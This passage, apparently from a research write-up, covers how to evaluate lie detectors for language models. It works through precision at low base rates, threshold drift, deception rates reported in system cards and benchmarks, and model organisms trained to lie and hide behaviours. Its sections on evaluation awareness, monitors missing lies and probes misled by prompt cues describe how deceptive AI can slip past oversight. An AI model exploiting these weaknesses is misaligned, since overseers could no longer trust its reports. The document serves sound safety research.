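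If one group has a much higher FPR, the tester can set a separate threshold for that group, as long as there is enough control data for it and the system can reliably recognise its members. The tester can instead use a single threshold strict enough for the group with the highest FPR. This keeps every group's FPR within the target but misses more lies in the other groups.

A model update calls for a retest because it changes the activations that a probe reads. The tester can first run the saved control replies through the updated model and score them at the old threshold. If false alarms increase, the change in activations has affected the probe. The tester can then have the updated model write new replies to the same prompts and score those. If the increase appears only in this second step, the cause is the change in the model's writing. A new judge model, system prompt or reasoning mode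 also requires a retest.

### What a change in the alarm rate can mean

Once the detector is in use, the operator can watch the share of responses that raise an alarm. This costs almost nothing and often gives the first sign of trouble. If b is the base rate of lies, r is recall and f is the FPR, the alarm rate is

b × r + (1 − b) × f.

The alarm rate alone can't show whether the FPR has changed, because it also depends on recall and on the share of responses that are lies. Suppose recall is 50%, the FPR is 1% and 0.1% of responses are lies, so the alarm rate is 1.05%. If the alarm rate rises to 2%, the FPR may have nearly doubled to 1.95%, or lies may have become twenty times as common. Visokay and colleagues face a similar problem with detectors of AI text. They can separate a change in recall from a change in the amount of AI text only by assuming how much recall is likely to have changed.

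Reading a random sample of the alarms resolves much of the ambiguity. In this example, real lies make up about 2.5% of alarms if the FPR has doubled, and about half if lies have become more common. A sample of 100 alarms would be enough to tell these apart if reviewers can recognise a lie. The operator can also rerun a fixed set of verified honest conversations every week. More alarms on these point to a change in the detector or the model's activations rather than more lying.

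A steady alarm rate is limited evidence that the detector still works, because the rate barely changes if the model starts telling lies that the detector scores low. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out the same weakness in safety classifiers, which block harmful prompts and replies. Harmful text that a classifier misses doesn't change the number of blocks.

They instead monitor the classifier's internal state with probes that estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. In a test, they added ten kinds of harmful material to the traffic, one at a time, and increased each one's share. The monitor detected all ten, but in the median case only after the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic. Lies in ordinary use are likely to be much rarer than that, so such a label-free monitor could easily miss a substantial increase. Reviewing a random sample of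 unflagged responses is a more direct check, but it takes a lot of work.

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

When honest traffic has changed, operators can set a new threshold on recent responses. Automating this, for example by resetting the threshold every week so that 1% of the past week's responses exceed it, can hide an increase in lying because those responses may include lies. If the model starts lying more, the threshold rises and the alarm rate returns to 1%.

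The table shows this for the equal-spread example, with the old threshold set for a 1% FPR.

| Share of responses that are lies | Alarm rate at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Alarm rate after reset | Recall after reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| 2% | 1.98% | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| 5% | 3.45% | 50% | 1% | 19% |

At the old threshold, the alarm rate more than triples as lies rise from 0.1% to 5% of responses, so somebody would probably investigate. With the threshold reset weekly, the alarm rate stays at 1% while recall falls by more than half. A gradual increase in lying is especially hard to notice, because each reset changes the threshold only slightly.

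Labelling a sample before changing anything reduces this risk. When their monitor reports a shift, Sandoval and Topcu label items from the current traffic, update the probes and test the update on separate labelled items. They accept the update only if it catches nearly as much harm as before and blocks only slightly more harmless content. If it fails, they label more items, up to a fixed budget, and then retrain the classifier. Under a limited budget, updating the probes was enough in 79 of 100 simulated shifts.

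After a successful update, their monitor also adopts the new mix of traffic as its reference, including the new harmful material at its current rate. A lie detector's operator should be wary of copying that step, because it would treat a higher rate of lying as normal. Removing confirmed lies from the recent sample before setting the threshold, using the review procedure for control data described earlier, and recording how many lies the reviewers found is safer. The operator can also keep computing the alarm rate at the original threshold, without sending the extra alarms to anyone, so that a slow rise remains visible after several recalibrations.

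## Working out precision when lies are rare

A reviewer who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be a real lie. This probability, the detector's precision, depends on the base rate of lies as well as on recall and the false-positive rate (FPR). A detector with 99% precision on a test set that is half lies can have only 1% precision in ordinary use, where lies are much rarer.

### From recall and FPR to precision

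Let R be recall, F the FPR and b the base rate. Out of all responses, a share bR are lies that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − b)F are honest responses that raise one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

The same relation is easier to use in mental arithmetic when written as odds, the ratio of real alarms to false ones:

precision / (1 − precision) = (R/F) × b/(1 − b).

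An alarm multiplies the odds that a response is a lie by R/F, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. With 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, that factor is 95. If lies and honest responses are equally common, the odds rise from 1:1 to 95:1. If one response in 10,000 is a lie, the odds rise from 1:9,999 to about 1:105, so a flagged response is still almost certainly honest.

| Base rate | Precision at R = 95%, F = 1% | False alarms per real alarm |
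|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.09 |
| 1% | 49% | 1.04 |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 105 |

When lies are rare, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising recall does. At a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 1%, raising recall from 95% to 100% increases precision from 8.7% to 9.1%. Keeping recall at 95% and halving the FPR to 0.5% increases precision to 16%.

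The base rate, true-positive rate and FPR must all use the same alarm unit, such as a response or a conversation. Suppose a million responses form 100,000 conversations of ten responses each, and 1,000 of the responses are lies, each in a different conversation. The base rate is then 0.1% per response and 1% per conversation. A tester who combines the base rate per conversation with the FPR per response can overstate precision several times over.

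### A day of one million responses

Suppose a model writes a million responses in a day and 1,000 of them are lies. A detector with an FPR of 1% and a recall of 73.2%, the corrected figure for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on role-playing data, would raise 732 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. Its precision would be 732/10,722, or 6.8%, and it would miss the other 268 lies.

A tester can also start from the precision that reviewers want, p, and solve for the FPR that it requires:

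F = R × b/(1 − b) × (1 − p)/p.

With recall held at 73.2%, the required FPRs are:

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 0.74% | 0.082% |
| 0.1% | 0.66% | 0.073% | 0.0081% |
| 0.01% | 0.066% | 0.0073% | 0.00081% |

These figures are optimistic because recall falls as the threshold gets stricter. In the earlier equal-spread example, with an AUROC of 0.95 and a base rate of 0.1%, precision reaches 50% only at an FPR of about 0.007%, where the detector catches about 7% of lies. Very low FPRs also require a lot of control data. Certifying an FPR of 0.073% at 95% confidence takes at least 4,100 independent control responses, and certifying 0.0081% takes about 37,000.

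### The polygraph and intrusion detection

The same arithmetic has long been used in human lie detection. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of polygraph tests to screen staff at federal laboratories for spies. It considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90. The committee thought this was better than real polygraph tests could be expected to achieve.

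| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Other employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

Normally distributed scores with equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.90 give the same two rows, so the example doesn't rely on an unusual ROC curve. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but clearing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

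The committee called this an unacceptable choice between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies. It advised that if agencies screened with the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, never directly to action against the employee. It also worried that agencies with too much faith in the test would relax their other precautions.

That worry applies to lie detectors too. In the example of a day with a million responses, an unflagged response has a 1 in 3,700 chance of being a lie, compared with 1 in 1,000 for all responses. An operator could truthfully announce that 99.97% of unflagged responses are honest, but 99.9% of all responses are honest even without the detector.

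*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the formula to a small computer network that logs a million audit records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At an FPR of 1 in 100,000, precision is only 66% even with perfect recall, and 58% with 70% recall. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2% even with perfect recall.

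Axelsson also asked how many false alarms people will tolerate. No experiments had tested this in intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half its alarms were false. Axelsson therefore expected a security officer to start ignoring alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all. If that carries over to lie detection, low precision also reduces the recall of the whole system, because reviewers who no longer trust the alarms dismiss real lies.

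When positives are extremely rare, even a tiny FPR is too high. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez et al., 2026) revisits an example in which a classifier searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. The classifier finds 9,900 of them, but with an FPR of 0.01%, it also returns 10 million documents in other languages.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting whether an agent will go on to do something unethical, reports precision at a base rate of 8%. At that rate, a detector with 90% recall and a 10% FPR has a precision of 44%. But the 8% is the share of users' queries that are malicious, which the researchers acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same detector's precision would be 0.9%.

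One model in the benchmark, GPT-5.4, had a precision of 100%, which shows only that the sample contained no false alarms. Even with no false alarms in 500 honest cases, the FPR could be as high as 0.6%. With GPT-5.4's recall of 69%, precision could then be as low as 91% at the 8% base rate and 10% at a base rate of 0.1%.

### What is known about base rates

Published rates of deception range from zero to 87%, mostly because they measure different things. The highest rates come from tests that give models a reason to deceive. Lower rates come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, which sometimes include results from ordinary or simulated traffic.

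| Source | Setting | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentDecept* | Everyday agent tasks under pressure | Runs with a misleading report to the user | Runs with a decisive verdict, 405 to 472 per model | 0% to 24.8% across nine models |
| GPT-5 system card | Three tests built to elicit deception | Responses classified as deceptive | Responses in each test | 9% to 17% for gpt-5-thinking, 47% to 87% for o3 |
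| GPT-5 system card | Conversations representative of production | Responses flagged as deceptive | All responses in the set | 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, 4.8% for o3 |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | Simulated internal coding tasks | Flags for any misalignment, severity 1 or 2 | 54,218 tasks | 13.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | Simulated internal coding tasks | Flags for any misalignment, severity 3 or above | 54,218 tasks | 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra, 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

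In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of misleading reports, with 114 in 459 runs. This count includes concealment and evasive wording as well as false claims. The judge could assign 109 of the cases to a type, and 90 of those were explicit false claims, so at least 19.6% of runs contained an explicit false claim. Claude Opus 5 had no misleading reports in 472 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6% if the runs were independent.

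Undecided cases can matter more than sampling error. Of GPT-6 Astra's 477 runs, 405 had a decisive verdict, and 7 of those (1.7%) had misleading reports. The other 72 were undecided, so the rate for all 477 could be anywhere from 1.5%, if none of the 72 had misleading reports, to 16.6%, if all of them did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition overlaps with lying but also covers minor cases, such as leaving out citations that the system prompt requires. In production-like conversations, a chain-of-thought monitor flagged 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model. In a test where o3 had to answer questions about images that the testers had removed, 87% of its responses were deceptive. A base rate taken from that test would be about 18 times the rate flagged in the production-like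 conversations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) simulates deployment by removing the last turn from past internal coding conversations and having the new model write it, while another model imitates the tools. A monitor grades the severity of the result from 0 to 4 across 11 categories of misaligned behaviour, only one of which is deception. Low grades include overclaiming success, while grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't anticipate and would strongly object to. GPT-6 Astra had more than 200 times as many flags at grades 1 and 2 as at grade 3, so the choice of which grades to count can change a base rate by two orders of magnitude.

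The news report *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts deception at less than 1% of real traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents.

### Why the true rate stays uncertain

Monitoring produces alarm rates, which count false alarms along with real cases and omit the cases the monitor missed. In the GPT-6 Astra tests, the highest severity grade has been assigned only to synthetic examples or by mistake, so its precision on real behaviour has been zero so far. A base rate of severe misalignment calculated from those alarms would consist entirely of errors.

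Missed cases can distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's monitor looked for misalignment in the chain of thought, and the company found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop from 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra could therefore come from lower recall. Other tests of the two models' actions also favoured GPT-6 Astra, so a real improvement is likely, but its size is hard to judge.

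Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original traffic. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that in 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that testers were evaluating its alignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in the tests than in deployment.

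Lie rates measured under pressure overstate the base rate in ordinary traffic, which contains less pressure. To convert one into a base rate, a tester has to know how much traffic involves similar pressure. If 1% of an operator's tasks do, and a model misleads users only in those tasks, a 24.8% rate under pressure gives a base rate of 0.25%, and a 1.7% rate gives 0.017%.

For the detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% FPR, a base rate of 2.1% would give 61% precision, and a base rate of 0.063% would give 4.4%. Both base rates come from system cards, but neither measures how often models lie. A reasonable approach is to calculate precision at several base rates, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and explain which seems most plausible for the intended use.

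### Estimating the rate of lies from alarms

An operator can try to work out the base rate from the detector's own alarms. Rearranging the earlier formula for the alarm rate, a = bR + (1 − b)F, gives

b = (a − F)/(R − F).

In the day of a million responses, the alarm rate is 1.0722%, so the formula gives (1.0722% − 1%)/(73.2% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But it works only if F is almost exactly right:

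| FPR used in the formula | Estimated rate of lies |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.24% |
| 0.95% | 0.17% |
| 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.03% |
| 1.10% | −0.04% |

Nearly all alarms are false, so the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers. Using an FPR that is 0.1 percentage points too low more than doubles the estimate, and using one that is 0.1 points too high makes it negative. Errors in recall have less effect. Using a recall of 60% or 90% instead of 73.2% changes the estimate only to 0.12% or 0.08%.

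Suppose the tester measured the FPR on 10,000 honest responses and found 100 false alarms. The 95% interval for the FPR is about 0.81% to 1.22%, so the estimated rate of lies could be anything from zero to 0.36%. Narrowing that range to between 0.05% and 0.15% would take about 290,000 honest responses, even if the FPR never drifted.

Those responses would also have to be free of lies. If the control data are a random sample of the same traffic, with the lies left in, their alarm rate will differ from the traffic's only by chance. The formula then gives a lie rate near zero, however often the model lies.

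The GPT-5 figures show how much the estimated share of deceptive responses depends on F. OpenAI tested its monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated its recall at 84% and its precision at 81%. With that recall and an alarm rate of 2.1%, the share of deceptive responses from gpt-5-thinking would be 2.5% if the monitor's FPR were zero, 1.3% if it were 1%, and 0.1% if it were 2%.

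The precision of 81% depends on what share of the internal set was deceptive, so it doesn't settle the question by itself. If half of the conversations were deceptive, the monitor must have flagged about 20% of the honest ones. But it flagged only 2.1% of all production-like responses, so it can't have flagged nearly that share of the honest ones there. Either deceptive conversations were a small minority of the internal set, or its honest conversations were much harder to classify than ordinary ones.

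The difference between the two models' deception rates is more reliable than either rate alone. If the monitor has the same recall and FPR for both models, o3's rate is about 3.2 or 3.3 percentage points higher at any FPR from 0% to 2%. The ratio is much less stable. O3's rate would be 2.3 times the other model's if the FPR were zero and 3.5 times if it were 1%.

This kind of correction was easier for Visokay and colleagues, who estimated how much of the web contains AI-written text, because they could learn their detectors' FPRs from pages archived before 2022. They let the error rates vary with language, length and type of site, and included the uncertainty in those rates in their final estimate. That estimate was about 24% in August 2026, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%. The raw share of flagged pages was much too high for the early years, when true prevalence was near zero. Lie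 detection has no equivalent of those old pages, because there was never a period when language models were known not to lie.

It is usually better to have people review a random sample of the alarms. If p is the share that turn out to be real, then

b = a × p/R.

If reviewers read 500 of the 10,722 alarms and confirm 34 lies (6.8%), the estimate is again 0.1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.14%. This method doesn't require the FPR, but it relies on reviewers being able to recognise lies. It also assumes that recall is the same in use as in the test. If recall in use is only half as high, there are twice as many lies as estimated. Because recall can't exceed 100%, a × p, here about 0.07%, is a minimum estimate.

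### When low precision is good enough

When alarms have 6.8% precision, a response that triggers one is 68 times as likely to be a lie as a randomly chosen response. A reviewer has to read about 15 such responses to find a lie, compared with 1,000 random ones. The 68-fold improvement equals recall divided by the alarm rate, or 73.2%/1.0722%.

Whether that is enough depends on what the operator wants to do. At two minutes each, reading all 10,722 alarms would take about 357 hours, or an eight-hour day for 45 people. A small team that read 200 randomly chosen alarms a day would find about 14 lies. That is plenty for learning whether the model lies and in what circumstances, although the examples will all be of the kinds that the detector can catch. But an operator who wants to stop every lie before it reaches a user would need to catch all 1,000, not just 14.

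The team can do better by reading the highest scores first. In the equal-spread example, with 1,000 lies in a million responses, the results are:

| Responses read | Lies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 1 | 0.1% |
| All 10,490 above the 1% FPR threshold | 500 | 4.8% |
| The 1,000 highest-scoring | 200 | 20% |
| The 100 highest-scoring | 55 | 55% |

Reviewing the highest-scoring responses first can also lower precision. In the earlier example where honest scores have twice the spread of lie scores, precision is 1.6% among all responses above the 1% FPR threshold but 0.6% among those above the 0.1% threshold, because odd but honest responses, such as fiction, fill the top of the list. The tester should check precision separately for the highest scores before telling reviewers to start there.

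### Weighing misses against false alarms

An alarm is worth reading if the chance that it flags a real lie, multiplied by the value of catching one, exceeds the cost of reading it. If reading an alarm costs $2 and catching a lie is worth $100, precision has to be above 2%, so alarms with 6.8% precision are worth reading. If catching a lie is worth only $10, the break-even precision rises to 20% and the same alarms are not worth reading.

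The right threshold depends on the precision of the extra alarms that loosening it would add. When higher scores are stronger evidence of lying, that precision is lower than the precision of all alarms together. In the first example of 1,000 responses, precision was 50% at the looser threshold, but only 27% (30 of 111) among the extra alarms. An operator whose break-even point was 30% should therefore have kept the stricter threshold.

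The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. Automatically blocking replies at 6.8% precision would block almost 14 honest replies for every lie. Low precision is easier to accept when the response is less disruptive. OpenAI's account of safety for long-running models describes a monitor that can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

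Misses matter most when a single lie can do great damage. An operator might accept hundreds of false alarms for each lie caught if an agent could be lying to hide sabotage, but probably not if a model could be overstating its progress on a routine task.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times as a middle course. A lie-detection team might similarly wait for a second alarm from the same agent before investigating fully, if the first suspected lie can't do serious harm in the meantime. But two alarms from one conversation are weaker evidence than they seem, because whatever causes one false alarm may well cause another.

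### Adding a second check

A second detector can examine just the responses the first one flagged. If it has recall R₂ and an FPR of F₂ on those responses, it multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by R₂/F₂.

Suppose a judge model checks the alarms from the day of a million responses, with 90% recall and a 5% FPR on those alarms. It keeps 659 of the 732 real alarms and about 500 of the 9,990 false ones. Precision rises from 6.8% to 57%, while overall recall falls from 73.2% to 65.9%. The judge reads only the 10,722 flagged responses, so an operator can afford a much more expensive model than it could run on all the traffic.

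This calculation goes wrong if the tester measures F₂ on ordinary honest responses, because the two detectors may make the same mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of the first detector's false alarms are fiction, and the judge flags 60% of fiction but only 5% of the remaining 4,990. The judge then keeps about 3,250 false alarms, and precision is 17%. If fiction is a small share of traffic, the judge's FPR on all honest responses could still be close to 5%, so testing it separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

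Visokay and colleagues ran into this problem with two detectors from the same company. The commercial version's errors were too closely correlated with the open version's for its output to count as independent evidence, so they used the commercial version only to check error rates.

The tester should measure F₂ on honest control responses that the first detector flagged, but there may be few of these. With 10,000 control responses and a 1% FPR, there are only 100. If the judge flags 5 of them, the 95% interval for F₂ is roughly 1.6% to 11.3%, so precision after the second check could be anywhere from 37% to 80%.

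A follow-up check is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different evidence, such as an agent's logs or the model's answer to the same question in neutral terms. The National Research Council noted that doctors sometimes screen with imperfect tests because a more accurate follow-up test is available, whereas the polygraph had none. Lie detectors for language models often do have such a follow-up, at least for claims about files, tools and known facts. A model's denial that it has a hidden goal is much harder to check.

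### Auditing a suspect model

Base rates can be far higher when someone has reason to be suspicious. An auditor might question a model that may have a hidden goal, or examine the responses around an incident. If 30% of the model's answers to the auditor's questions are lies, a detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% FPR has a precision of 97%.

However, the FPR here has to be measured on matched honest responses, meaning honest answers to similar questions. Questions about hidden goals and secret instructions are unlike ordinary requests, and a detector with a 1% FPR on everyday traffic might flag 20% of honest answers to them. Precision would then be 61%. Matched responses are a poor guide to false alarms in ordinary use.

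An auditor may also not need to know which answers are lies. Suppose 200 answers produce 20 alarms, when an honest model would produce about two. That is strong evidence that the model differs from an honest one, even if several of the alarms are false. The difference might come from the model's style rather than from lying, in which case asking more questions would only produce more false alarms. The auditor can test for this by asking the model questions on topics it has no reason to lie about, and by putting the audit questions to a version from before the suspect training.

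## Why balanced constructed datasets overstate usefulness

The precision calculations took recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) as given. Both are usually measured on a constructed dataset, split about evenly between lies and matched honest responses. A detector can do very well on such a dataset and be nearly useless on ordinary traffic, and the even split is only part of the reason.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of the lies in a balanced test set and flags 1% of the honest responses. The table shows this hypothetical detector moving from the test set to ordinary use in three cumulative steps: lies become rare, everyday responses replace the matched ones, and harder lies replace the constructed ones.

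| Setting | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 90% | 1% | 98.9% |
| Lies are 0.1% of responses | 90% | 1% | 8.3% |
| Everyday honest responses | 90% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Harder lies | 30% | 4% | 0.7% |

Precision falls furthest at the step where lies become rare, and F1 drops from 0.94 to 0.15. This step is also the easiest to correct for, because the tester can recalculate precision with only an estimate of the base rate. Class balance doesn't affect recall, FPR, AUROC or balanced accuracy. The last two steps do change recall and FPR, and no formula predicts by how much, so the tester needs different data.

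Four problems can distort recall, FPR or AUROC:

| Problem | What it distorts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The lies are of an easy kind | Recall and AUROC are too high | Test on kinds of lie that were not in the training data |
| A cue such as the system prompt gives the label away | Recall and AUROC are too high, or the FPR on matched responses is too low | Put lies and honest answers under the same prompt, and try a classifier that reads only the text |
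| The honest items are unlike real traffic | FPR is usually too low | Score real traffic at the saved threshold |
| The tester chose the layer, threshold or training run on the test set | Whichever number guided the choice looks too good | Fix every choice, then score new data once |

Unrepresentative harmless examples also affect detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detector thresholds for a 5% FPR on curated prompts. At those thresholds, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

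### Prompted lies and trained lies

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared two ways of causing lies. One was to prompt 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. The test set has about 5,000 responses and uses 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, for example through direct instruction, pressure or role-play. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. From these results alone, one would expect lie detection to get easier as models improve.

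The researchers then tested the same detectors on 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing academic citations or deliberately getting maths wrong in English. To make each organism, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's responses under that prompt, had another model make small edits, and trained the original model on the edited responses without the system prompt, so that it lies even when its prompt doesn't tell it to.

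The table gives median results for three of the detectors. The reply-averaging probe is a re-implementation of the one by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-averaging probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
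| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Cooney and colleagues describe the prompted figures as results for the organisms' base models. Those figures don't quite match the paper's per-model results, where the "did you lie?" probe scores 0.88 and 0.93 on the two base models, so the probe's real drop may be larger.

Between prompted and trained lies, the reply-averaging probe's AUROC fell by 0.16, and its balanced accuracy fell almost to chance (0.5). A trained lie still outscored an honest answer in about three pairs out of four, so some of the ranking survived. The threshold set on Alpaca, however, no longer separated the two groups. It happened to work well on prompted lies, where recall was about 70 percentage points above the FPR on matched honest responses. On trained lies, the difference was only about 4 points, probably because most of the lies now scored below the threshold,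 along with the honest answers.

Moving the threshold would recover only part of the loss. If scores are normal with equal spreads, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68, and only by flagging 32% of honest answers. At a 1% FPR, it would catch about 8.5% of lies. A new threshold is the remedy when balanced accuracy falls sharply but AUROC stays high. Here the ranking had also become much worse, so the probe itself needed improving.

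The fourth detector, a judge model that reads the chain of thought, did best on the organisms, with a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their method favoured the judge. They had discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which left only lies that a reader of the reasoning had a good chance of spotting. On prompted lies, the judge scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two base models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before answering.

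The trained lies differed from the trivia lies in both their subject and how they were caused. To separate these effects, the researchers took the system prompts behind the organisms that hide a belief about the user's gender and gave them to a base model that had not been trained to lie. The reply-averaging probe and the unrelated questions had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 on these prompted lies, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so the training, rather than the subject, seems to have made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

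A better probe can recover much of the ranking performance. In October 2026, *Telling FIBS*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reported a median AUROC of 0.94 on the seven types of organism, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe. The new probe reads six layers instead of one and was trained on 163,016 transcripts. The comparison is inexact because FAR.AI used different questions and honest answers, and only one of the two base models.

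In a related test on those seven organisms and an eighth, the median AUROC was 0.91, but median recall at a 2% FPR was only 40%. Recall for individual organisms ranged from 5% to 94%, and two with nearly equal AUROCs, 0.90 and 0.91, had recalls of 17% and 42%. Asking the organism whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" was much simpler and did about as well, catching a median of 39% of lies.

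### Kinds of lie that were not in the training data

The most common way to make a detector look better than it is is to test it on the kinds of lie it was trained on. Hopkins and colleagues measured this effect in an August 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, for which they collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. Some models gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, some pretended to be less capable than they were, and some gave a false account of how they had reached an answer.

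The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, training on half the kinds of lie and holding out the other half. Half of the test items were lies. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than asking a model without the fine-tuning. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

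Whether a detector caught new kinds of lies seemed to depend on their surface resemblance to the lies it was trained on. A detector trained on false denials of ability in an ASCII task also recognised deliberately bad chess, where the model again claims to be less able than it is. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned what agreement or denial looks like in each setting rather than features common to lying across settings.

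Probes show the same pattern. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, probes trained on instructed lies had an average AUROC of 0.99 on lies of that kind and 0.67 on other kinds. For probes with access to hidden layers, adding training data beyond about 560 transcripts continued to raise AUROC on instructed lies but slightly lowered it on the others. A developer who keeps adding data while the score on instructed lies improves could therefore end up with a detector that catches fewer lies of other kinds.

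Even the lower AUROCs don't reveal how a detector would perform at a low FPR. Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC for a sensible reason, since a fine-tuned model's probabilities may be badly calibrated and any fixed threshold would then be arbitrary. But they report no recall at a fixed FPR, and an AUROC can't fill the gap:

| AUROC | Possible recall at 1% FPR | Recall if scores are normal with equal spreads |
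|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% to 96% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0% to 76% | 8.5% |
| 0.70 | 0% to 71% | 6% |

The FPR in this table was also measured on the honest half of the test set, not on ordinary traffic. Judging whether the detectors are fit for use would require measuring the FPR on ordinary responses and recall on new kinds of lies at the same threshold.

### Cues that give the label away

A detector can also score well without detecting lies, by responding to something else in the test set that always accompanies them. The system prompt is the most likely candidate, because researchers often use it to make the model lie.

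Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, train a deception probe with a recipe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They take a true fact, cut off its last five words, and place the rest after each of two prompts, one that calls the assistant honest and one that calls it deceptive. The probe reads only the tokens of the fact, since the prompt contains the label and would make the task trivial. The prompt still influences what the probe reads, because a model's activations at each token depend on everything before it. The fact is identical in both versions, so any difference in the probe's score must come from the prompt. The probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, or only that the prompt mentions deception.

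One of their test sets has the same structure. In each of its 27 scenarios, the honest and deceptive versions give the same answer, and only the information in the system prompt differs. A probe could score very well on this set by recognising prompts that call for deception. In ordinary use few prompts do, so the probe would rarely find the cue it relies on.

von Klinski and colleagues built a check for this problem. They had models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so the prompt alone reveals the label. In the stricter version, the true and false answers both follow the role's prompt. The table gives AUROCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

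| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the role's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus wrong answers given on instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The first two probes fell below 0.5, so they tended to rate the true answers as more deceptive than the false ones. Losing a useful cue would only bring a probe down to 0.5, but the shared prompt also reverses other cues. A true answer from a flat-earther is both unlikely and disobedient, so a probe that has learned to associate honesty with obedience will rate it as more deceptive than a false one.

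Another experiment separated obedience from truth. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. One reply gave the correct answer, 13, in round brackets, and the other gave a wrong answer, 11, in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the obedient wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception had reversed scores in several of the other tests. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had passed the shared-prompt test, but it failed this one with an AUROC of 0.032.

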